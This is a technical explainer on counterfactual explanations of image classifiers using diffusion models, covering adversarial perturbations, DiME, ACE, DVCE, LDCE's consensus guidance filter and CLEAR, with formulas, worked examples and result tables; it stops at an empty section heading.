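# Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers built on pretrained text-to-image latent diffusion models

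## What is a visual counterfactual, and why use a pretrained text-to-image model?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a breed of dog, a smiling or unsmiling face, or a road scene in which a car should stop. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of weights, and they return a class and a score but no reason. A visual counterfactual explanation can help show why a classifier chose a class. It is an edited version of the picture, as close to the original as possible, that the classifier assigns to a different class chosen beforehand. For example, if adding black and white stripes to a horse in a photograph changes the class to "zebra", the classifier responds to stripes. If the edit that changes the class alters only the grass behind the horse, the developer has probably found a fault.

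Saliency maps, a more familiar tool, highlight the pixels that most influenced the classifier's answer, but they don't show what about the highlighted region mattered. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) gives the example of a tumour classifier for MRI scans, where a counterfactual can help a doctor judge whether a region's shape, size or texture drove the diagnosis.

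Making such edits requires a model that can generate realistic images. Researchers used to train one for each dataset they studied. Since 2023, several groups have instead used large, general-purpose pretrained text-to-image models, mainly Stable Diffusion, which generates an image from a written description. This avoids the extra training and works for a far wider range of subjects. However, the pretrained model may have been trained on few images of the kind being classified, and its own associations between words and images may influence the explanation.

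### The smallest change that alters a decision

The idea of counterfactual explanations took shape in a debate about law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted explanations that an organisation could give to people affected by its automated decisions without disclosing its model's inner logic. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and explains that it would have granted the loan if they had earned £45,000. This explanation describes only facts outside the model and how they would have had to differ. Borrowing a phrase from philosophy, they describe the ideal counterfactual as the closest possible world in which the decision is different.

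They turned this into an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f(x')$ the model's output for it, $y'$ the output one wants to see, and $d$ a measure of distance. The squared term is a classification loss, which vanishes when the model gives the wanted output. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much that counts against staying close to $x$; in practice one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is near enough to $y'$. Work on images usually writes the same objective as a weighted sum,

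$$\min_{x'}\;\lambda_c\,L\big(f(x'),y'\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x),$$

where $L$ is typically the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted class. In what follows $f$ is the target classifier, meaning the classifier that the user wants to explain, and $y'$ is the target class.

A decision usually has more than one useful counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues started the search from different random points and kept the different solutions, since several close counterfactuals can be more informative than the closest one alone. They also noted that a counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the decision was independent of it, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the dependencies.

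### Why changing the pixels directly fails

A digital image is a long list of numbers, so one could feed it straight into this objective. The usual tool would be the gradient of the loss, which gives for every pixel value the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Stepping the opposite way brings the image nearer to the target class:

$$x'=x-\eta\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y')\big)$$

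This is the targeted form of the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a standard attack on neural networks. Every pixel value moves by the same tiny amount $\eta$. To a first approximation, the loss falls by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 entries, so changes too small to see add up to enough to change the predicted class. The result is an adversarial perturbation, a change that flips the classifier's answer but means nothing to a human viewer. It still satisfies the objective very well, because the class has flipped and the distance is tiny.

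Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem and called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggested informally that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, so the search finds a world that is close but not possible. They had the same problem with a much simpler dataset of law students, where race could only be 0 or 1 but the unconstrained search proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0. They fixed it by running the search with race set to 0, then to 1, and keeping the closer solution, but no comparable rule separates real photographs from the rest of pixel space.

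One type of remedy is to change the classifier. Adversarially robust classifiers, which are trained to withstand such attacks, have gradients that do produce visible and meaningful changes. But *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko et al., 2022) notes that they are less accurate than ordinary classifiers. A method that works only for robust classifiers also cannot explain the ones people actually use. Other researchers limited the permitted edits, for instance to swapping regions between two photographs. The prevailing approach is to have a generative model produce the edit, because a model trained to make realistic images keeps the search near such images. The first generators used were variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), followed by diffusion models in 2022.

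### How researchers score a counterfactual

Adversarial examples show that a changed label is too weak a test, and researchers require counterfactuals to be valid, close to the original and realistic. If any one of these requirements is dropped, a trivial answer can meet the others. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, note that one could replace the image with an entirely different one of the target class. The result would be valid and realistic but would not show what mattered in the original.

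For validity the measure is the flip rate, the share of edited images that the target classifier assigns to the target class.

Realism is usually a matter of the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes the real and the edited images through an older network called Inception, summarises each set of internal features by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu-\mu'\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\big),$$

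with lower values for more realistic sets. A method that barely touches its images scores well here for the wrong reason. Split FID (sFID) corrects for this by comparing the edited versions of one half of the dataset with the untouched originals of the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging.

Two related metrics measure closeness. S3, short for SimSiam Similarity, is the cosine similarity between the original and edited images in the feature space of SimSiam, a network trained without labels. Face similarity (FS) is the same quantity computed with a face-recognition network, to measure whether the face still looks like the same person. Higher values of both mean the edited image is closer to the original, though researchers disagree on whether higher is always better.

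Counterfactual Transition (COUT) is higher when sparse changes flip the class. It copies pixels from the edited image into the original in batches, starting with the most altered, and records the probabilities of the target and original classes at each step. The score is the area under the target class's curve minus the area under the original class's, and lies between −1 and 1.

Two further measures, used mostly for faces, track what else the edit changed. The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) is the average number of attributes, such as glasses or a beard, that differ after the edit according to a separate attribute classifier. A low MNAC suggests a precise edit, but the measure also penalizes edits that correctly expose a classifier's reliance on a correlated attribute, since they must change that attribute too. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon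 and Jurie, 2022) therefore introduced the Correlation Difference (CD). For each other attribute, CD compares its correlation with the edited attribute in the dataset's labels to the correlation between the changes that the edits produce in the two attributes, then sums the absolute differences.

### How a latent diffusion model makes and alters an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images by predicting it, whether there is a little or a lot. Applying the model repeatedly can turn pure noise into an image. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed representation of the image, which requires less computation.

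The compression comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a smaller array $z_0=E(x)$, the latent, and the decoder $D$ turns the latent back into an image $D(z_0)\approx x$. The latent holds the content and layout, and the decoder fills in fine texture.

To prepare training examples one adds Gaussian noise to the latent. The amount depends on a time step $t$ that runs from 1 to $T$:

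$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The fixed numbers $\bar\alpha_t$ fall from almost 1 to almost 0, so at small $t$ the latent is nearly intact and at $t=T$ it is nearly all noise. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent, the time step and a text prompt $c$, and its training minimises the squared error of its guess at the noise:

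$$\mathbb E\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\rVert^2$$

The network receives the prompt as a list of vectors called the text embedding. Because the training images come with captions, the network learns which predictions go with which words.

Solving the noising equation for $z_0$ gives an estimate of the clean latent after a single call to the denoiser, and the decoder turns that into an estimate of the clean image:

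$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad \hat x_0=D(\hat z_0)$$

At high noise this one-step estimate is blurry because it averages all the clean images that could lie beneath the noise. A sampler such as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) therefore removes the noise gradually. It computes $\hat z_0$, adds back slightly less noise than before to get $z_{t-1}$, and repeats until $t=0$.

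To edit an existing image, the program encodes it, adds noise up to an intermediate step $\tau$, and denoises from there instead of starting from pure noise. The coarse layout survives the noise, while the denoiser generates new details. A larger $\tau$ allows bigger changes but preserves less of the original.

Compression alone does not remove the adversarial problem. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) tried gradient search directly on an autoencoder's latent and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Running a diffusion model on the latent made the changes more meaningful.

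### Two ways to steer the denoising

So far nothing pulls the image towards a target class. The methods for doing that rest on the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy latent, which points towards more probable images. The denoiser already supplies an estimate of it, up to a factor and a minus sign:

$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

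The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt. The sign is negative because noise leads away from clean images, so the direction back toward them is opposite to the noise.

Suppose now that the image should satisfy a condition $c$, such as "golden retriever". Bayes' rule gives $p(z_t\mid c)=p(z_t)\,p(c\mid z_t)/p(c)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients removes $p(c)$, which does not depend on the image, and leaves

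$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t\mid c)=\nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t)+\nabla_{z_t}\log p(c\mid z_t).$$

The last term is the gradient of a classifier. Classifier guidance takes it from an external classifier and adds it to the denoiser's prediction with a strength $\eta$:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}\log p(c\mid z_t)$$

For counterfactuals, this is the natural place to use the target classifier. But the classifier was trained on clean photographs, so its output is unreliable on partly noised images. The methods below differ largely in how they obtain a clean image for the classifier at every step.

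Classifier-free guidance does without the external classifier. During training the developers drop the prompt from some of the examples, so that the same network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. Rearranging the Bayes equation then gives a classifier gradient for free:

$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p(c\mid z_t)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

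The difference in the numerator is known as the implicit classifier. No one trained it to classify, yet it estimates how to change the latent so that the image fits the prompt better. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates this difference by a weight $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

The implicit classifier is learned entirely from the generator's captioned training images, independently of the target classifier. Classifier-free guidance towards "golden retriever" therefore produces an image that reflects what the generator has learned to associate with those words, regardless of which features the target classifier uses.

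### DiME, ACE and DVCE

The first diffusion-based methods did not use prompts. Their generators worked on pixels, without an autoencoder, and took no class label, so a classifier had to guide the image towards the target class.

DiME, introduced by Jeanneret and colleagues in 2022, handles the problem of noisy input by giving the classifier a clean image at every denoising step. It first adds noise to the original up to step 60 of 200. At each step on the way back, it runs the rest of the denoising chain to get a clean image, computes a classification loss and a perceptual loss on that image, and uses the gradient to correct the current noisy image. The perceptual loss penalises distance from the original. Backpropagating through the whole chain would take too much memory, so DiME approximates the result by dividing the gradient by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. If the class does not flip, DiME raises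 the weight of the classification loss and starts again. On face photographs from the CelebA dataset, the flip rate was 97.9 per cent, against 19.7 per cent for a variant that applied the classifier directly to the noisy images. However, one explanation takes about 1,800 runs of the denoiser, because the chain is run for 60 steps, then 59, then 58 and so on. The generator also needs the classifier's training images, though not their labels. *MaskDiME* (2026) adds a pair of adaptive masks, guided by the classifier's gradients, to confine the edit to the relevant places.

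*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), by the same three researchers, presents ACE, which uses an adversarial attack to produce the explanation. As *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes, ACE adds noise to the candidate image up to an intermediate step, denoises it completely, and only then passes it to the classifier. The denoising removes fine adversarial patterns, so the attack can succeed only through changes that survive it, which tend to be visible and meaningful. A second pass then finds the regions that changed and blends them into the original, leaving most of its pixels untouched. ACE still needs a generator for the dataset. The computation it requires grows with the number of diffusion steps multiplied by the number of attack steps, because the gradient of every attack step must pass back through the denoising.

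DVCE, from Augustin and colleagues, feeds the classifier the one-step estimate of the clean image, so each step needs only one call to the denoiser. It also rescales the classifier's gradient and the gradient of the distance term to fixed lengths, so that the same settings work across images and classifiers. With an ordinary classifier, this alone produced hardly any visible change. DVCE therefore adds an auxiliary classifier that is adversarially robust and, at each step, measures the angle between its gradient and the target classifier's. If the angle exceeds a set limit, DVCE projects the robust gradient onto the edge of a cone around the target classifier's gradient; otherwise it uses the robust gradient unchanged. As long as the limit is below 90 degrees, a small enough step still raises the target class's score in the target classifier. The method thus needs both a diffusion model and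 a robust classifier for the dataset, and the robust classifier can shape the explanation more than the target classifier does. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that the robust classifier produced meaningful-looking guidance even when the target classifier was random.

The methods differ considerably in the computing resources they need to run. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced TIME, a method based on Stable Diffusion, and compared it with their two earlier methods on the same computing cluster.

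| Method | Trillions of operations per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 1,004 | 163 |
| ACE | 279 | 62 |
| TIME | 98 | 45 |

The figures for TIME are its worst case, and they leave out any training beforehand.

### What a pretrained text-to-image model promises

The larger saving in time comes from that training. Jeanneret and colleagues estimate that DiME and ACE need days of training before the first explanation, while TIME needs hours because it learns only a few new word embeddings and leaves the generator unchanged. They add that training a generator from scratch is cumbersome and may not give adequate results when data are scarce. Stable Diffusion has already been trained on a collection of captioned images far larger than any classifier's dataset they could have used.

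The other practical reason to use a pretrained model is that it doesn't require access to the classifier's training data. A hospital may let outsiders query its classifier but refuse to release the scans it was trained on, so they can't train a matching generator or robust auxiliary classifier. Schrodi, Farid and colleagues make this their central argument in a later revision of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. They call their method, LDCE, universally applicable, limited only by what the generator covers. To support this claim, they used one general-purpose variant of Stable Diffusion to explain four classifiers of quite different design, for everyday objects, faces, pets and flowers.

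Text input makes it easy to switch between such subjects. To target a new class, one writes its name into a template, such as "a photo of a sunflower, a type of flower", which is not possible with a generator that takes no text. Because the vocabulary is open, the classes need not come from a list that the generator's developers drew up.

In practice, the methods provide these benefits to varying degrees. The version of TIME that Jeanneret and colleagues tested still needs data, because it learns one of its embeddings from the classifier's complete training set, though without labels. LDCE requires no training, but Schrodi and colleagues still tuned several of its weights by hand on a few examples from each dataset. They also concede that general-purpose generators may do poorly in specialised fields such as biomedical imaging, where restricted data are most common.

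In 2022, before these methods appeared, Augustin and colleagues also objected in principle to conditioning the generator on the class. They argued that information about the target class should ideally come from the classifier alone, and that a class-conditioned generator might introduce its own bias. They therefore chose a generator without class labels, but then needed a robust classifier to provide guidance that the target classifier's gradients could not. A text-to-image model already contains class knowledge in its implicit classifier. That classifier could replace the robust one as a guide to which changes are meaningful, without extra training, provided it does not also determine the changes themselves. LDCE tries to meet this condition by using the implicit classifier only to reject parts of the target classifier's gradient, without adding the implicit classifier's own gradient.

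## How does consensus guidance filter a classifier's gradient?

LDCE applies classifier guidance with the target classifier's gradient, but much of that gradient would only produce an adversarial perturbation. Its consensus guidance filter therefore compares the gradient with the direction of the generator's implicit classifier and deletes the parts where the two disagree.

### The algorithm, line by line

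LDCE first encodes the original image $x$ and adds noise to the latent up to an intermediate step $\tau$. It skips every second step of the noise schedule to save time, leaving 500 steps. For photographs of everyday objects and pets, $\tau$ is 191, so the edit starts a little over a third of the way to pure noise. Schrodi and colleagues give this starting point as the fraction 0.382 in their published code.

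At each step $t$ the denoiser then runs twice on the same latent, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. Call the two predictions $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$. LDCE uses the prediction without the prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, for the one-step estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0$, and passes that image to the target classifier. It then computes one gradient for the classifier and one for the distance to the original, both with respect to the noisy latent:

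$$g_t=-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}\log p_f(y'\mid\hat x_0),\qquad r_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}d(\hat x_0,x)$$

Here $p_f(y'\mid\hat x_0)$ is the probability that the target classifier gives to the target class, and $d$ is the sum of absolute pixel differences, which favours edits that leave most pixels unchanged. Both vectors are added to the predicted noise. Because the sampler removes this noise, the latent moves in the direction opposite to these vectors, towards a higher probability and a smaller distance.

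In the 2023 version of their paper, Schrodi and colleagues put a plus sign in front of the gradient of $L$, where $L$ is a loss. The 2024 revision has a minus sign instead, which works only if $L$ stands for the log-probability. The resulting vector is the same in both versions.

The reference for the filter is the implicit classifier, $h_t=\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing$. Like $g_t$, it describes how to change the latent so that it belongs to the class, but $g_t$ comes from the target classifier and $h_t$ from the generator's captioned training images. LDCE divides both into non-overlapping patches, numbered by $i$, and measures the angle $\varphi_i$ between them in each patch. A threshold $\gamma$ decides what happens next:

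$$\hat g_{t,i}=\begin{cases}g_{t,i}&\text{if }\varphi_i\le\gamma\\[2pt]0&\text{if }\varphi_i>\gamma\end{cases}$$

In the experiments, each patch was a single position of the latent. In Stable Diffusion, a position holds four numbers that together represent a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Filling the rejected patches with the implicit classifier's direction instead of zeros would introduce changes that come from the prompt and that the target classifier's gradient does not support.

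Finally LDCE combines everything into a new noise prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon_t=\epsilon_\varnothing+\eta\left(\lambda_c\frac{\hat g_t}{\lVert\hat g_t\rVert}+\lambda_d\frac{r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert}\right)\lVert\epsilon_c\rVert$$

The DDIM sampler uses $\hat\epsilon_t$ to compute $z_{t-1}$, and the loop repeats. After the last step the decoder turns $z_0$ into the counterfactual.

Dividing by the lengths, as in DVCE, scales the surviving gradient back to the same total length however many patches the filter deletes. If all patches had equally long gradients and only 12 per cent survived, each survivor's gradient would become almost three times as long as it would have been without the filter. The filter thus concentrates the classifier's influence in fewer places without changing its overall strength.

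### Two generators and their settings

Schrodi and colleagues tested the algorithm with two generators. LDCE-txt uses a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that its developer had fine-tuned for 256 by 256 pixel images, and the condition $c$ is a text prompt. LDCE-cls uses a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a benchmark that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and $c$ is a class label. The LDCE-cls generator is therefore dataset-specific when the target classifier was also trained on ImageNet. Only LDCE-txt shows what a general text-to-image model can do, but testing both shows whether the filter helps with each kind of generator.

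The strength $\eta$ is 2 throughout. The hand-tuned settings differ by dataset:

| Version and dataset | Threshold γ | Starting step | Classifier weight | Distance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE-cls, ImageNet | 45° | 191 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| LDCE-txt, ImageNet | 50° | 191 | 3.95 | 1.2 |
| LDCE-txt, faces | 90° | 160 | 3.95 | 3.5 |
| LDCE-txt, flowers | 45° | 250 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| LDCE-txt, pets | 45° | 191 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

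Flowers start from a noisier latent than the rest, which lets the denoiser change shapes more. Faces have the shortest run and the largest distance weight, as one would expect for edits like adding a smile. They also have a far looser threshold.

### A worked example at 50 degrees

Take one position of the Stable Diffusion latent, where the classifier's vector is $g=(0.6,\,-0.2,\,0.1,\,0.3)$ and the implicit classifier's is $h=(0.5,\,0.1,\,-0.2,\,0.4)$. The cosine of the angle between them is

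$$\cos\varphi=\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}=\frac{0.38}{0.707\times0.678}\approx0.79,$$

so the angle is about 38 degrees. That is below 50, and LDCE keeps $g$ exactly as it was, with nothing of $h$ mixed in.

Suppose instead that the implicit classifier's vector is $(0.1,\,0.5,\,0.4,\,-0.2)$. The dot product is then −0.06, the cosine about −0.13 and the angle about 97 degrees. LDCE replaces $g$ with four zeros, so the classifier has no effect at this position during this step.

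Some patches pass by luck. In four dimensions, the angle between a fixed direction and a completely random one has a probability density proportional to $\sin^2\varphi$. Integrating up to the threshold, with $\gamma$ in radians, gives the share of unrelated directions that pass:

$$P(\varphi\le\gamma)=\frac{\gamma-\sin\gamma\cos\gamma}{\pi}$$

This is about 9 per cent at 45 degrees, 12 per cent at 50 degrees and 50 per cent at 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, the test removes only patches where the classifier's direction points against the prompt.

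In 2023, Schrodi and colleagues used 55 degrees for faces, which lets about 16 per cent of random directions through. Between the two versions, COUT rose from 0.34 to 0.61 for smile edits and from 0.33 to 0.58 for age edits, while FID hardly changed. Higher COUT means that sparser changes flip the class, so the stricter 55-degree filter may have been discarding useful parts of the gradient. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the starting step and both weights also changed.

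LDCE compares the two latents in small patches, one at each position, so the filter can keep the classifier's gradient on a dog's ears, for instance, and drop it in the grass. If LDCE compared the latents whole, each would be a single vector with 4,096 entries. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so they would practically never pass a 50-degree threshold, and a failed test would remove the entire gradient.

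### What the filter gains and what it costs

The clearest evidence about the filter comes from an ablation in which Schrodi and colleagues ran each version with and without it. They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, and the target classifier was ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. For each photograph, they drew the target class at random from the four nearest classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, so a dog would usually turn into a similar dog.

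Besides FID and sFID, the results include two measures of realism, precision and recall. Precision is the share of edited images that lie close to a real image in the feature space of another network, DINOv2. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to an edited image in that space.

| Version | FID | sFID | Precision | Recall | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE-txt without filter | 38.0 | 44.2 | 77.9% | 82.4% | 98.5% |
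| LDCE-txt | 21.0 | 26.5 | 79.2% | 90.3% | 84.4% |
| LDCE-cls without filter | 21.7 | 27.1 | 78.9% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| LDCE-cls | 14.0 | 19.3 | 81.7% | 94.6% | 83.1% |

The filter makes the images much more realistic. With it, the general-purpose generator reaches about the same FID as the ImageNet generator does without it. sFID falls by a similar amount, so the improvement doesn't come merely from leaving images untouched. Schrodi and colleagues describe the unfiltered results as blurry and unrealistic.

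But the filter also raises the share of images that LDCE-txt fails to flip about tenfold, from 1.5 to 15.6 per cent. A failed edit doesn't explain anything, because the target classifier still doesn't predict the intended class.

Whether this is a good trade depends on why the classifier changed its answer in the lost flips. If it was responding to meaningless patterns, those flips explained nothing useful, and the higher flip rate was partly misleading. If it was responding to a real feature that the generator doesn't associate with the class name, the filter removed a valid explanation. The ablation can't distinguish these cases, because neither FID nor the flip rate measures why the class changed. A failed flip is at least easy to notice, whereas a flip that depends on an invisible pattern may be wrongly attributed to a visible change in the image.

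Schrodi and colleagues concede that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal. They found that a feature suppressed in one counterfactual may survive in another, and recommend generating several per image. The sampler is deterministic, but it starts from random noise, so each run can produce a different edit.

They also claim that the filter only slightly affects the content of the counterfactuals and that the target classifier remains the driving factor. They support this with side-by-side pictures with and without the filter. The claim is hard to reconcile with a drop of 14 or 15 percentage points in the flip rate, which shows that the filter often determines whether there is a counterfactual at all.

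To check what caused the remaining flips, the researchers took a finished counterfactual, restored one 64 by 64 region of the original at a time, and recorded how much the target class's probability changed. The regions with the largest effect were those with visible changes, such as the new spots when a poodle became a dalmatian. This suggests that the visible edit caused the flip. However, the researchers show only two images, and restoring a region that size also removes any invisible pattern in it.

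### Why LDCE abandons DVCE's robust classifier

DVCE handles the same noisy gradients with an adversarially robust classifier. Augustin and colleagues found that when only a Swin Transformer, which is accurate but not robust, guided the diffusion process, a photograph of a ladybug hardly changed, yet the network classified it as a weevil with probability 0.99. When the robust classifier helped guide the process, the image visibly became a weevil, and the Swin Transformer gave it the same probability.

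The help comes through the cone projection, for which DVCE sets a limit of 30 degrees. Let $v$ be the target classifier's gradient, $w$ the robust classifier's gradient, and $w_\perp$ the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. A projected gradient then points along

$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert}.$$

In 2023 Schrodi and colleagues generated counterfactuals for 100 images and compared the two gradients at 100 time steps. The angle between them exceeded the 60-degree limit in 97.73 per cent of the pairs, so DVCE almost always has to project. They attribute the large angles to the number of dimensions. An image has 196,608 pixel values, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular.

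The visible changes seem to come from the robust classifier, though that figure alone doesn't prove it. The formula gives the target gradient more weight in $u$, with 0.87 parts to the robust gradient's 0.5. But when Schrodi and colleagues removed the target classifier from DVCE and used only the robust one, the results looked nearly identical in all eight examples they show, including a tench turned into an eel and a rooster turned into an ostrich. This is probably because the target gradient, though longer, consists mostly of fine noise that leaves no visible trace, as in the ladybug example.

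Eight chosen examples with no numerical measure of similarity are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the earlier finding that DVCE produced meaningful-looking edits even for a random target classifier. A user therefore can't tell from a DVCE image which features come from the classifier under study.

Augustin and colleagues had suggested replacing the projection with another way of cleaning the gradient, and consensus guidance is one. Schrodi and colleagues stress that their filter can only suppress features, whereas DVCE's robust classifier can also add them. This is clearly true for a single patch, since LDCE either keeps the classifier's vector or deletes it.

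Consensus filtering can turn noise into a push towards whatever the generator associates with the class name, even though every number in the filtered gradient came from the classifier. If the target classifier's gradient were pure noise, about 12 per cent of its patches would still pass a 50-degree threshold because they happened to point the prompt's way. If all patches were equally long, the surviving gradient would have an average cosine of about 0.27 with the implicit classifier's direction over the whole latent, whereas random vectors of the same dimension typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Normalisation would then restore the gradient to full strength. A real classifier's gradient is not pure noise, and how much this matters in practice is an empirical question.

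### CLEAR: softening the conflict

In *CLEAR*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that LDCE compares one classifier with another and then keeps or deletes whole patches. Their newer method avoids a class-dependent reference by comparing the classifier's gradient with the generator's current direction of movement, and it weakens only the part of the gradient that opposes that direction.

Their generator uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The network predicts a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the noisy latent should move to become a clean one. Time runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished latent. CLEAR starts at 0.6, with a latent that is a mixture of 60 per cent original and 40 per cent noise, and takes 20 steps. At each step it extrapolates along the velocity $v_t$ to estimate the clean image:

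$$x_t=D\big(z_t+(1-t)\,v_t\big)$$

It then computes $u_t$, the direction in the latent that most quickly lowers the classification loss. If $u_t$ and $v_t$ form an angle of 90 degrees or less, CLEAR leaves $u_t$ alone. Otherwise it splits $u_t$ into a part that lies along the velocity and a part at right angles to it:

$$u_\parallel=\frac{u_t\cdot v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert^2}\,v_t,\qquad u_\perp=u_t-u_\parallel$$

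Only $u_\parallel$ works against the generator, and CLEAR reduces it in proportion to the conflict:

$$\hat u_t=u_\perp+(1-\beta_t)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta_t=\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{-\cos(u_t,v_t)}{0.5}\right)$$

At 120 degrees or more, $\beta_t$ is 1 and the opposing part disappears. The method adds the result to the velocity and caps the classifier's contribution at the velocity's length.

The numbers from the second half of the worked example show how gently CLEAR filters the gradient. Let $u_t$ be $(0.6,\,-0.2,\,0.1,\,0.3)$ and $v_t$ be $(0.1,\,0.5,\,0.4,\,-0.2)$, which are 97 degrees apart. LDCE would delete a patch with this angle. CLEAR gets $\beta_t\approx0.25$, removes a quarter of the opposing part, and passes on roughly $(0.60,\,-0.18,\,0.11,\,0.29)$. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, CLEAR kept between 83 and 89 per cent of the opposing part on average. Those averages correspond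 to angles of about 93 to 95 degrees under the formula for $\beta_t$, so most conflicts were mild.

Conflicts between the classifier and the generator became more frequent towards the end of the process in all five tasks, although one would expect the two to agree more as the target class takes shape. The conflicts also became weaker towards the end. They were strongest early in the process for the ImageNet classes and in the middle for smiles and ages.

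The second half of CLEAR restricts where the edit can occur. Grad-CAM, a saliency method that uses the classifier's internal activations, marks the pixels that matter most for the target class. CLEAR keeps the top 5 per cent for smiles, 12 per cent for age and 30 per cent for ImageNet, then takes the largest connected region and widens it slightly. It updates this region at every step and applies the classifier's gradient only inside it. At the end, CLEAR copies every pixel outside the region from the original photograph, which removes the small errors that an autoencoder makes when it reconstructs a background.

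Zeng and colleagues report far better realism than LDCE-txt:

| Task | LDCE-txt FID | CLEAR FID | LDCE-txt sFID | CLEAR sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 13.6 | 2.18 | 25.8 | 17.4 |
| Age | 14.2 | 4.11 | 25.6 | 19.0 |
| Sorrel horse and zebra | 82.4 | 24.3 | 107.2 | 31.3 |
| Persian and Egyptian cat | 121.7 | 26.7 | 162.4 | 42.1 |
| Cougar and cheetah | 91.2 | 21.6 | 117.0 | 35.5 |

CLEAR had a flip rate of at least 99.6 per cent in every task. It was faster than LDCE-txt and 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME.

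Much of this advantage has little to do with how CLEAR handles conflicts. CLEAR uses the same type of autoencoder as Stable Diffusion, but one of its flow-matching models was trained on the face dataset and the other on ImageNet, and neither takes text. Its generators are therefore dataset-specific, so the comparison with LDCE-txt changes both the guidance and the generator. The copied background also helps, most of all on plain FID.

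Zeng and colleagues tested the rule in an ablation on a single task, smiles. With the classifier's push unmodified, CLEAR's FID was 4.47, already far below LDCE-txt's 13.6. Weakening the part that opposed the consensus lowered the FID to 2.18 at almost the same flip rate. Removing that part completely gave an FID of 3.66 and lowered the flip rate to 95.6 per cent. Partial removal therefore worked better than either extreme, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the gap to LDCE-txt.

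They also took LDCE's scores from the 2023 version, which understates its COUT on faces. For smiles, they list 0.34 for LDCE and 0.65 for CLEAR, but the revised LDCE reaches 0.61. The difference in FID hardly changes.

The restricted region deserves more caution than the guidance rule when the goal is to understand a classifier. Because edits can change only the pixels Grad-CAM selects, they can't reveal a feature that Grad-CAM missed. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that copying the background perfectly does not show that the region was the right one. The region's size also matters, since shrinking it from 5 to 3 per cent of the pixels lowered the flip rate for smiles from 99.6 to 88 per cent.

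Because CLEAR compares the classifier's gradient with an unconditional velocity, its guidance rule cannot favour what a generator associates with a class name. For the same reason, it doesn't test whether a change is meaningful for the class, and it doesn't remove a harmless-looking pattern at right angles to the velocity. The rule needs only a velocity, so it should also work with text-to-image models that use flow matching, but Zeng and colleagues did not test any.

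## How can learned words explain a classifier without its gradients?

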